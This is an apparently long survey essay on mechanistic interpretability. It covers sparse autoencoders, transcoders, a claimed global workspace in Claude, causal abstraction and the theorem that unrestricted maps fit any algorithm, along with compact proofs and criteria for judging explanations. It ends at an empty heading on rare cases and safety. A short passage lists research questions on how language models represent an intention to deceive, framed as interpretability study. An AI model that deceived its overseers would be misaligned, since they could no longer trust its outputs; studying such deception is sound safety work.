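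Splitting might be harmless. If a feature for red splits into features for scarlet and crimson, we can recover the red feature by grouping them, much as the researchers group features by hand. The larger dictionary then describes the same thing in more detail. Which dictionary we should use depends on what we want to explain, as it did for Sophie the pigeon.

A general feature is harder to recover when a more specific one takes over some of its cases. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for American cities that is inactive for New York and Los Angeles, because those cities have features of their own. The label "American cities" fit the general feature in a smaller dictionary but no longer fits the corresponding feature in the larger one, so the description changes even if the reconstruction error falls.

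As a sparse autoencoder's dictionary grows, it can reconstruct the network's activations more accurately without its features settling into a single list. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that features at several levels of generality should exist side by side. Some researchers have begun to train sparse autoencoders with such features, which seems a better aim than looking for the one correct dictionary size.

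### Matching outputs by other means

A replacement can also match the original on some inputs without computing its outputs in the same way. In a 2023 study, Dan Friedman and colleagues trained transformers on controlled tasks, including one with nested brackets, and then simplified the transformers' internal representations. The simplified versions could match the originals on inputs like those in the training data, but followed them less closely on unfamiliar structures.

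Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the same risk, that a transcoder could reconstruct its training data perfectly and still compute a different function, with large errors outside that data. In one example, they prompted a model for the country that goes with Copenhagen. Transcoders trained separately on each layer showed a chain of Copenhagen features exciting one another through several layers. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in the first layer. Its graph is easier to read, but if the original model does repeat the step in several layers, the graph shows a different causal structure from the model's.

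The replacement model is an idealization in Norton's sense, and the researchers can justify it by intervening on both models. When they ablated features in the original model, the graph's estimates of which other features would be most affected were fairly accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.72. This is good support for using the graphs to generate hypotheses, but the correlation is too low to rely on a single edge without testing it.

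Parameter decomposition, a newer approach, divides the network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts. The parts are meant to sum to the original weights. If they do, the full set leaves no residual and describes the original network rather than a substitute. However, a set of weights can be divided in endless ways, so an exact sum doesn't show that the parts have separate functions. An explanation that uses only a few parts for each input can also introduce error. Ameisen and colleagues mention parameter decomposition among several approaches that had shown initial success on a small scale.

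### A global workspace in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, make the much higher-level claim that several versions of Claude have something like a global workspace. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, the brain has many specialised processes that work separately, and we become aware of information when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can use. Gurnee and colleagues argue that Claude can report and reason with a small set of its representations, while most of its processing goes on without them.

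To find these representations, they measured how small changes to the stream at one layer affect the model's final activations. They averaged the results over positions in 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Here h is the stream at the chosen layer and h_final is the stream at the end of the model, at the same token or a later one. Combining J with the model's output weights gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving h along that direction makes the model more likely to write the token, now or later. The researchers define the "J-space" as the set of activations built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

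In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" and left everything else unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet.

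The directions might be only one of many ways to change the answer. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues found each hidden concept by a separate method, averaging the activations on prompts that imply it. They split the result into parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part accounted for about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it worked on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the outside part worked on 28%, which fell to 6% when they stopped the new concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

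The J-space never explained more than 10% of the total variance in the model's activations. This is a reason to distrust reconstruction error as a measure of what an account has missed, because a dictionary could in principle reproduce 90% of the variance and still omit nearly everything the model uses to answer questions of this kind.

The claim can be tested because it implies that some tasks don't use the J-space. In another experiment, Sonnet read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Sonnet changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. The results were similar for eight passages. If the direction for "Spanish" were simply where the model stores the language, the swap should have affected both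 tasks.

The J-space's effect on what the model reports is less surprising, since the researchers chose its directions for their effect on the output, as they acknowledge. They also acknowledge that Claude lacks some of the structure that the theory attributes to the brain, including clearly separate processors and loops that send information back to them. "Workspace" is therefore best read as an abstraction that describes what the representations do and omits the mechanism. The claim that Claude and the brain share a mechanism would be false or at least unproven.

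Outside checks are still limited. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, comment on the claim, but Anthropic was still revising its report as they wrote, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* attempts to reproduce a small example on an open model.

The account also doesn't predict the result of every swap. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether one swap would work for many questions, so that replacing France with China would change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised that to 101, so some of the first failures happened because the swaps were too weak, not because the model wasn't using the concept.

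The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor result on number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the workspace, and then the claim needs an exception. Or it may represent them in the workspace along different directions from those for the number words, and then the alignment map is wrong but the claim may survive. Researchers could try to learn better directions from interventions, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues did for hierarchical equality, and then repeat the swaps on new questions. If the learned directions worked even when the researchers held the rest of the J-space fixed, that would favour the first explanation.

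## Whether any algorithm can be read into any network

A high-level account may score poorly because the alignment map is wrong, so researchers look for a better map. But if they can use any map, they might find a match whatever the network is doing. Philosophers raised this worry about computers in general long before anyone tested it on neural networks.

### Rocks, walls and programs

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that any ordinary object runs any simple program, if running a program only means passing through states that match the program's. For example, a traffic light goes from red to green to amber and then repeats. A rock warming in the sun is in a different state each minute. If we label its states in minutes 1 and 4 "red", those in minutes 2 and 5 "green", and those in minutes 3 and 6 "amber", the rock goes through the traffic light's program twice. John Searle similarly claimed that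 the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matches the program's structure. Both were arguing against the idea that having a mind is a matter of running the right program.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that to implement a program, a system must also behave correctly in situations that never arise. If the traffic light has a button that turns it red, there must be something we can do to the rock that would put it into a "red" state, and the labels give us no reason to expect that there is. Chalmers also divided a program's state into components, such as the light's colour and whether anyone has pressed the button. Each component must correspond to its own part of the system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do.

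Causal abstraction makes this reply precise, because interventions test what would happen in other situations. But the principle Geiger, Harding and Icard proposed lets researchers translate a network into new variables before dividing it into parts. If the translation is unrestricted, a stronger version of Putnam's argument becomes possible.

### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task, if the alignment map may include any reversible translation of each layer. The interventions are like interchange interventions, in that they use only values that the network can reach from real inputs. The theorem has five conditions:

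1. We can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as we can with texts and digital images.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. At every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right output for every input.

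Sutter and colleagues think these conditions are reasonable for language models. They prove that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly loses no information, provided its activations have unlimited precision.

The hand-built equality network doesn't meet the conditions. Its hidden units h₁ and h₂ are 0 whether the first two inputs are both 0 or both 1, so no map can recover the identity of the objects from the first hidden layer. An account in which that layer stores the first object is therefore false.

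### How the proof works

If no layer loses information, each layer's activations identify the input. We can therefore number the inputs and map a layer's activations to new variables that each hold the input's number. With two variables, input 17 becomes (17, 17). We can then compute any variable in the algorithm, such as whether the first two objects match, from either new variable.

Suppose we now run the network on input 17 and overwrite the first variable with its value from input 42. The result is (42, 17), which no real input produces, so we can pair it with any unused pattern of activations. We work out what the algorithm would output if its variable came from input 42 and everything else from input 17, then choose a pattern that makes the network give that output. There are always enough unused patterns because activations can be any real number. The full proof repeats this construction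 layer by layer.

A map built this way contains a list of the algorithm's answers. After an intervention, the network only has to turn the activations we chose into the output we wanted. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting and note that the theorem doesn't guarantee anyone could learn such a map from examples.

### Maps that learn the task themselves

To find out what researchers could learn in practice, Sutter and colleagues compared rotations with more flexible, non-linear maps, which were small reversible neural networks. On the first task they tested, hierarchical equality, the three-gate account's score fell substantially in the third layer when they used rotations, as though the network had combined the two comparisons by then, but it was nearly perfect in every layer when they used non-linear maps. Non-linear maps also scored over 80% on networks with random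 weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

Another experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. Let a, b and c indicate whether each of three pairs of objects matches. The task is to say whether a and b are both true or b and c are both true. One algorithm computes "a and b" and "b and c" separately and then checks whether either is true. Another computes "a or c" and then checks whether b is true as well. The researchers trained some networks to use the first algorithm and others to use the second.

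With rotations, the algorithm that a network had learned scored perfectly from the second layer on, while the other algorithm scored about 0.75 in one set of networks and 0.65 in the other. With non-linear maps, the two algorithms scored almost the same. This result is especially damaging because the researchers knew which algorithm each network had learned.

They also studied language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. Their account had one intermediate variable, which records whether the person giving the object is named first or second. The two smallest models never learned the task. Even so, non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on untrained models of every size.

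An untrained model can't perform the task, so the map must have learned to do so. A test that included runs without swaps would catch this. When nothing is swapped, a reversible map returns the original activations and the model gives its usual answer, so an untrained model would fail on ordinary sentences even if its output matched the account after every swap. Such runs wouldn't help with the networks that had learned the rival algorithm, because those networks do perform the task.

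Flexible maps didn't always succeed. The rival account of hierarchical equality, in which the network stores the first object, scored about 50% with every kind of map. The activations apparently contained the necessary information, since no two of 1.28 million inputs produced the same ones. A map trained on only 1,000 examples scored over 99% on them, but with the full training set it never exceeded 55%. The map probably had too little capacity to memorise so many cases.

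### Many accounts of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports a related problem that arises without any translation. The researchers trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of the inputs, p and q, is true. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit. There are several ways to compute the function, such as checking that p or q is true but not both, or checking separately for "p and not q" and "q and not p".

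They first ran each of the network's circuits with everything else removed and found 85 that always gave the right output. For each of these, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates so that every gate's value followed from those before it. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

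Several readings are possible partly because a neuron can have more than two levels of activation. If a neuron adds two binary inputs, p and q, its activation is 0, 1 or 2. With a threshold of 0.5 it computes "p or q", and with a threshold of 1.5 it computes "p and q". Both readings are true, but a reading passes the test only if it also makes sense of the later neurons.

The number of accounts grew quickly with the size of the network, as these medians show.

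| Units in each hidden layer | Readings of circuits | Perfect matches for algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The medians leave out networks for which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of accounts, but going beyond about four functions didn't reduce it further. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

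These results show that explanations aren't unique, but the test isn't trivial, since some accounts failed it and some networks had no valid account at all. We therefore still learn something about a network when an account passes.

Some of the accounts are also compatible with one another. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 that take over when other heads are disabled, so two circuits can each be able to do the same job. Accounts disagree more seriously if, according to one, the network computes "p and q" on the way to its answer and, according to another, it never does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counts both kinds of difference as conflicts, so its totals probably overstate the number of real disagreements.

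### The second equality circuit

Geiger, Harding and Icard's test case is the circuit in which D₂ computes the final answer directly and nothing depends on D₁. This circuit translates into the three-gate circuit when B₁ is the value of D₁ and B₂ is whether D₁ equals D₂.

On the input (1, 1, 0, 0), both pairs match and every variable is 1. The table shows what happens if we try to make the circuit treat the first pair as different.

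| Intervention | Output |
|---|---|
| Set B₁ to 0 in the three-gate circuit | 0 |
| Set D₁ to 0 in the second circuit | 1 |
| Set D₁ to 0 and change D₂'s rule to "A₃ and A₄ differ" | 0 |

Only the last intervention reproduces the three-gate result, and only because we have given D₂ a new role. If D₁ broke, the circuit would still give the correct output for every input, whereas the three-gate circuit would give some wrong outputs if B₁ broke.

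Geiger, Harding and Icard are nevertheless inclined to say that the second circuit implements the three-gate algorithm, at least if we only want to explain its behaviour on a fixed set of inputs. We can learn from the translated variables how to control the output in terms of "same" and "different", which is much of what we want from a causal explanation. They also argue that B₁ represents whether the first pair matches, because B₁ carries that information, the circuit uses it, and an intervention can make B₁ wrong about the pair.

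It seems better to say that the circuit, as described, doesn't implement the algorithm. The description leaves open how D₂ works. If D₂ contains three gates of its own, the circuit implements the algorithm there, and D₁ is a spare copy of one comparison. If D₂ looks up the answer in a table of 16 cases, nothing inside it compares the pairs. We would need to look inside D₂ to find out how it works, because a translation of D₁ and D₂, however clever, can't show us that.

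### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest reply to the theorem is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This excludes the second circuit, because no linear map turns D₁ and D₂ into a variable that is 1 exactly when they are equal. The restriction also restored the difference between the two algorithms in networks whose algorithm was known. In the largest Pythia model, the score of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance on the task.

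A good reason to prefer linear maps is that each unit starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, so the next layer can easily use information that a linear map can extract. The network may not be able to use a variable that only a complicated map can find.

But some networks store information in other ways. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks, studied by Róbert Csordás and colleagues, that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. The direction of an activation pattern encodes the symbol, and its order of magnitude encodes the symbol's position. A rule that allowed only linear maps would miss this. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model.

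Linear maps can also be too permissive. In some of Sutter and colleagues' tests, linear maps scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of a task. Sutter and colleagues say their results incline them to think that information is stored linearly, but that they can't justify this formally.

A compromise is to report how the score changes as the map becomes more complex. For the largest Pythia model, the most complex map scored almost perfectly throughout training, but the simplest non-linear maps did so only later in training. The comparison shows that a simpler map was enough once the model was trained, but it doesn't establish how complex a map can be before we should stop trusting it.

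### Interventions that we can carry out

Perhaps an account should count only if researchers can find and perform the interventions it requires. This would exclude the account in which the equality network stores the first object, because nobody has found a map that works beyond a small set of examples. But it would accept accounts of the untrained Pythia models, for which researchers did find maps. It would also make the verdict depend on computing power, since a larger map might succeed where a smaller one failed, even though the network follows the same algorithm in both cases.

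This reply also wouldn't exclude the second equality circuit, since anyone who simulates the circuit can easily replace D₂'s rule. We could go further and allow only interventions that set a part to a fixed value. But that would also rule out rotations, which change the rules for several neurons at once, and the best evidence that trained networks follow the three-gate algorithm depends on rotations.

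### Predicting new inputs

A map that contains a list of answers should fail on inputs that aren't on the list. Sutter and colleagues tested this by training their maps on sentences with one set of names and testing them on sentences with none of the same names. For the untrained 410-million-parameter Pythia model, even the non-linear map failed. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did fairly well. Of the replies considered so far, this one best separates what the network has learned from what the map has learned.

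The new inputs have to differ from the training inputs in the right way. In the earlier experiment, the untrained Pythia models scored 100% even on sentences that the maps hadn't seen in training, apparently because those sentences reused the same names. The algorithm that a network had not learned to use also scored well on unseen examples when the map was non-linear.

A more demanding test is to predict the network's own behaviour on new versions of a task. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, who used only linear maps to find variables in language models. In one task, a model has to say whether a price lies between two numbers, and a new version might give the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The variables helped predict models' behaviour on new versions where other prediction methods could fail. Roughly, a model answered correctly when it had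 matched the new input to the algorithm it already used.

The same idea explains why the second equality circuit is unsatisfying. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If she follows the three-gate algorithm, she should be able to use arrows in place of faces, because only the comparison of the second pair has to change. If she has instead memorised the answer for each combination of shapes and faces, we have no reason to expect this, even though both hypotheses fit every answer she has already given.

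If a map makes wrong predictions, we have a reason to reject it without first deciding how networks store information. But two accounts may make the same predictions on every input we try, and an account may be right about one range of inputs and wrong about another.

### Accepting many accounts

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* considers whether we need a unique explanation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If several accounts of a network let us predict and control it, we might likewise keep them all and use whichever is convenient. We could instead choose the account with the smallest circuit, but a single extra unit is a poor reason to reject a completely different account.

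This is a good response to non-uniqueness, because we can accept that a neuron computes both "p or q" and "p and q", depending on the threshold, just as we can accept descriptions of one network at different levels. But it is a poor response to the theorem, because if every algorithm for a task passes the test, we learn from a pass only that the network performs the task and meets the theorem's other conditions, which we could have found out without naming an algorithm.

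Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest a more positive view of the theorem, as a method for controlling a network in terms people understand. But to use this method, someone has to work out the algorithm's answer for each intervention and then find activations that produce it. This controls the network's output without explaining how the network normally arrives at it.

### Whether approximations escape the problem

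The triviality objection doesn't apply to an approximation that uses the network's own variables. If we round a network's weights, we can compare the copy's activations directly with the original's, with no map to adjust. The same is true of formulas for a network's outputs. Yip and colleagues, for example, compared the clock and pizza formulas with the same fixed set of numbers, the network's scores. Several formulas might fit equally well, so an approximation may not be unique, but we can't make a bad formula fit by changing a map.

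An arbitrary algorithm is easier to read into a network when the abstraction is approximate, because we have to map the network's state to the algorithm's before we can measure the error. The untrained Pythia models had zero error after interventions, entirely because of the map. An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 90% therefore means little unless we also know which maps the researchers allowed and which inputs they tested them on.

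The formula v = gt gives much too high a speed for the falling body after ten seconds, and we can't fix that by redefining "speed", because the word already has a meaning. But a high-level variable in a network gets its meaning partly from the alignment map, so if we change the map until the error disappears, we may have changed what the account claims rather than shown that it was right.

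## Criteria for judging explanations at several levels

Two research teams each explained how a network performs the same algorithmic task. Both explanations looked valid, but they described incompatible mechanisms. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses this case to argue that interpretability researchers lack agreed standards for choosing between explanations.

Most proposed standards for explanations concern six things. An explanation should be simple and faithful to what the network computes internally. It should predict what the network does on new inputs and help people control the network. Ideally, it should also apply to more than one network and agree with explanations at other levels. These standards apply differently to approximations and abstractions, because an approximation needs a small error, while an abstraction needs a good reason for what it leaves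 out.

| Standard | What it asks of an approximation | What it asks of an abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Its values are close to the network's activations and outputs | Interventions on its variables match interventions on the network |
| Simplicity | Each correction reduces the error enough to justify its length | It has few variables, and its alignment map is simple |
| Prediction | The error stays small on new inputs, or we know where it grows | The same variables and alignment map work on new inputs |
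| Control | It gives roughly the right size for an intervention's effect | Setting a high-level variable has the same effect however we do it |
| Unification | The same formula fits other networks after we adjust its constants | Networks with different weights share its variables and rules |
| Fit with other levels | A lower-level account shows why the error is small | A lower-level account shows how the network carries out each step |

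An explanation that is both abstract and approximate has to meet the standards for each. The standards can also conflict. When Zhang and colleagues restored 63 parts to the GPT-2 circuit, it became more faithful but less simple.

### Explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect standards from four traditions in the philosophy of science. They call a property an explanatory virtue if explanations that have it are more likely to be true. An explanation in mechanistic interpretability must concern the network itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a causal chain step by step, and make predictions that could turn out wrong. The virtues help us choose among explanations that meet these requirements.

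Some of the virtues are about probability. An explanation E is accurate if it gives a high probability to what researchers observed, and precise if it rules out most of what they might have observed instead. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also measure how well E connects separate observations, x₁, x₂ and so on:

co-explanation = log [P(x₁, x₂, … | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × …)]

Suppose E implies that two networks use the same algorithm, but leaves open which of two equally likely algorithms it is. The probability that a given network uses the first algorithm is ½, and the probability that both do is also ½. Dividing this joint probability by ¼, the product of the individual probabilities, gives 2, so E scores one bit, the base-2 logarithm of 2. An account in which the networks are unrelated would score zero.

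Ayonrinde and Jaburi take consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn. An explanation is fruitful if it succeeds on data that nobody had when they devised it. From the physicist David Deutsch they take the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that small changes make it worse. They define such an explanation as a local maximum of

log P(observations | E) − k(E)

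where k(E) is a measure of E's complexity. By this standard, "the model counts brackets" was easy to vary, because changing one word improved its predictions without making it more complex.

The remaining tradition values explanations that appeal to general laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues.

The framework's ratings cover four methods, including sparse autoencoders. They concern what researchers look for when they use a method, so a good rating doesn't mean that the resulting features are correct. Sparse autoencoders do well on accuracy, because researchers routinely measure how well the features reconstruct a network's activations. They do poorly on unification and general laws. They do only moderately well on being hard to vary, partly because some features help with reconstruction but barely affect the network's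 output, so a researcher could alter them without much consequence. The other reason is that researchers often enlarge the dictionary without a clear justification.

An explanation's simplicity rating depends on how we measure simplicity. Researchers usually count the active features, but Ayonrinde and others have proposed counting the bits needed to describe them. If we ignore how active each feature is, it takes 10 bits to pick one from a dictionary of 1,024 features and 20 bits to pick one from a dictionary of about a million. Describing eight features from the larger dictionary takes 160 bits, which is more than the 100 bits needed for ten features from the smaller one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that counting bits avoids unwanted feature splitting and gives researchers a principled way to choose the size of the dictionary.

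The framework is a useful checklist, but it has no rule for weighing one virtue against another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the weighting can depend on the researcher's goals. The ratings are also their own judgments, and Jaburi is helping to develop compact proofs, an approach they single out as promising.

### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) judge an explanation by how much it helps them prove about a network. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, to report the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies what it attends to.

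The simplest way to prove how accurate a network is would be to run it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. This gives the exact accuracy but doesn't explain how the network works. A shorter proof uses an explanation to cover many inputs at once. Gross and colleagues showed that these networks must answer an input correctly if they answer certain simpler inputs correctly. Each simpler input contains at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. The researchers had to check only these inputs, assuming the order of numbers that was worst for the network. In still shorter proofs, they grouped together all the numbers well below the largest and made worst-case assumptions about them too.

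Gross and colleagues call this kind of assumption a pessimal ablation. Researchers who test a circuit in the usual way might set the unexplained activations to their averages, but a proof has to allow for the worst-case values. The table compares the average results of three proofs across the 151 networks.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
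| Check only the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

Checking only the simpler inputs makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. Grouping the smaller numbers makes the proof only another 16 times shorter and lowers the bound by another 25 points. The networks' real accuracy is 99.92% in every row. The bounds are lower because the researchers assumed the worst about whatever they didn't calculate.

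Some of the proofs approximate the attention calculation by a single pattern that depends only on the size of each number. In networks whose real weights were closer to this approximation, proofs of the same length tended to establish a higher accuracy. This suggests that the accuracy bound partly measures faithfulness, although the relationship was moderate and the task is very simple.

The main obstacle to useful bounds is error with no known pattern. If a network has 100 small errors, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the size of their sum is typically about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the four matrices in the attention calculation separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. Yip and colleagues' proofs about modular addition had a similar problem. Wu and colleagues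 have since applied compact proofs to networks that learned group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

These bounds also apply to accuracy, which measures how well the network does the task. The method allows other scores, so a researcher could try to prove a bound on how often a network agrees with a high-level account, counting cases where both give the same wrong answer.

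### Explanations that fall short of proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, thinks that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes heuristic explanations, which assume that the parts of a network don't interact in any special way unless someone has found that they do. Similarly, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but it is a reasonable estimate if we treat the digits as random, and we would revise it if someone found a pattern. For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, a heuristic explanation came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

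ARC measures the quality of an explanation in bits, by adding the length of the explanation to the surprise that remains once we have it. In ARC's example, a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs "true" for all 256 combinations.

| What we have noticed | Bits for the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
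| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates do too, so one half negates the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs "true" for three-quarters of random inputs, so noticing the gate reduces the surprise of each result from 1 bit to about 0.415. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes another 15 bits and hardly lowers the total, but adding the pattern of AND and OR gates explains the circuit's behaviour completely. A small gain from one refinement is therefore weak evidence that an explanation can't be improved further.

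Counting bits would also penalize an alignment map that contains a list of answers, because the list would make the explanation longer. This is a promising reply to Sutter and colleagues' theorem that any algorithm for a task can match any suitable network. However, ARC built the example circuit to contain the pattern, and was still designing methods to find such explanations in neural networks when it published the post.

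### Whether networks have joints

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) ask how best to carve a network "at its joints", a phrase from Plato that suggests the network has natural parts to discover. Neurons and attention heads are poor candidates for these parts because many of them have several functions. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that networks may use concepts and methods that people wouldn't think of, as when a transformer used trigonometry to add. Researchers who look only for human concepts could miss them.

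Williams and colleagues object that the metaphor assumes one division is correct regardless of what we want to know. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules, and none of these is the one correct level. Likewise, a researcher who wants to control a network's outputs may need to divide the network differently from one who wants to detect deception. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

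The two positions are closer than they look, because Sharkey and colleagues also take purpose into account. They define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* opposes pluralism more clearly. It argues that a network's own computations contain a unique explanation of its behaviour. An account is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate states match the network's at each layer, so matching the outputs isn't enough. This definition suits approximations better than abstractions, whose match with the network depends on the choice of alignment map.

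Our purpose can determine which question we ask, but not which answer is true. Someone who cares only about ordinary lists can reasonably say that the bracket model counts, but no purpose makes this true of very long lists. Williams and colleagues can accept this, since they require causal understanding. A network's structure can rule out many divisions and still leave more than one.

### Objections to bottom-up research

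In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that researchers should start with high-level properties. They think networks are similar in complexity to the atmosphere, which meteorologists study without tracing every molecule. They doubt that a paragraph could describe the behaviour of a model whose weights take up terabytes. If it could, we could presumably replace the model with something much smaller.

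This is a good point about whole models. In modular addition, for example, anyone who knows the trigonometric formula can do the sums without the network. But an explanation of one behaviour doesn't have to replace the whole model. The three-step account of how GPT-2 chooses a name is short, and it is meant to explain only that behaviour.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also criticise the field's record. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and those neurons did worse when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025, DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, after finding that a simple baseline detected harmful intent better. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, in which researchers identify and alter patterns of activity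 across many neurons. Hendrycks has worked on this method.

Williams and colleagues reply that mechanisms exist at many levels, so the search for them isn't reductionist. The two approaches also overlap in more recent work. Gurnee and colleagues used swaps to alter patterns across many neurons in Claude, as in representation engineering, but they did so to find out which tasks use those patterns.

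Comparing a method with a baseline tests its practical use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat practical use as a kind of fruitfulness and cite a 2025 post by Sam Marks that proposes validating progress in interpretability through downstream applications. For example, researchers have tested whether sparse autoencoder features help to remove knowledge from a model or build more reliable classifiers. Such tests make it harder for researchers to settle for an explanation that is only plausible.

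But practical tests are more useful for judging methods than particular explanations. Someone can steer a model with an activation pattern without knowing why it works. Conversely, a sparse autoencoder might find features that the model uses and still do worse at a task than a classifier trained for it.

### Fit with accounts at other levels

Several researchers have taken standards from neuroscience, where people have long studied one system at several levels. Vilas and colleagues, like He and colleagues, want accounts at different levels to constrain one another. Knowing what a system computes narrows down the algorithms it might use, and knowing how it is built rules out algorithms it couldn't run. For example, a network with fixed attention can't run the clock algorithm, even if the clock formula fits its scores well.

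Neuroscience also shows that low-level detail may not be enough. He et al. point out that a complete map of the neurons and connections in the worm *C. elegans* didn't explain how the worm behaves. According to Vilas et al., scientists had long known which circuits in the human brain process speech, but they understood the role of each part better only after researchers proposed the steps of the computation.

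He and colleagues list questions that researchers could ask about deception in language models at each level:

| Level | Question about deception |
|---|---|
| Computational | What counts as lying, and what determines whether the model lies? |
| Algorithmic | How does the model represent the truth and an intention to deceive, and how does it combine them? |
| Implementation | Which layers, units or attention heads do this? |

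They say that most research has concentrated on implementation. But without an answer to the first question, a researcher who finds a "deception" feature can't tell whether it responds to lies, honest mistakes or fiction.

Agreement between explanations at different levels is weak evidence if the explanations aren't independent. A researcher who assumes that a model counts brackets may look for a component that stores the count and interpret whatever they find to fit that assumption.

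### Leaky abstractions

Programmers call an abstraction leaky if they still need to know the details it is meant to hide. On one view, Marr's levels are leaky in language models because the boundaries between them are not strict, so low-level effects can show up in a model's behaviour.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant figures and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and does the same after adding the other 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Real computers are far more precise, but when two possible next tokens have almost equal logits, a tiny difference can change which one the model writes, and then the rest of its answer. An account of the model's reasoning that ignores rounding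 can't predict these changes.

The claim that the bracket model counts is a leaky abstraction because it omits the model's averaging. In both cases, Woodward's condition of conditional irrelevance fails. A leaky abstraction is therefore an approximate one whose errors depend on a detail it omits.

A high-level account can be useful even if it leaks, meaning that lower-level details sometimes change the behavior it describes. A computer program can crash when the machine runs out of memory, but its source code still explains most of what it does. A leak is less serious if we can predict when it will happen. For example, hardware details can change which token a language model picks when two tokens are nearly tied, and we can add that exception to the account without describing the hardware.

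### Rare cases and safety

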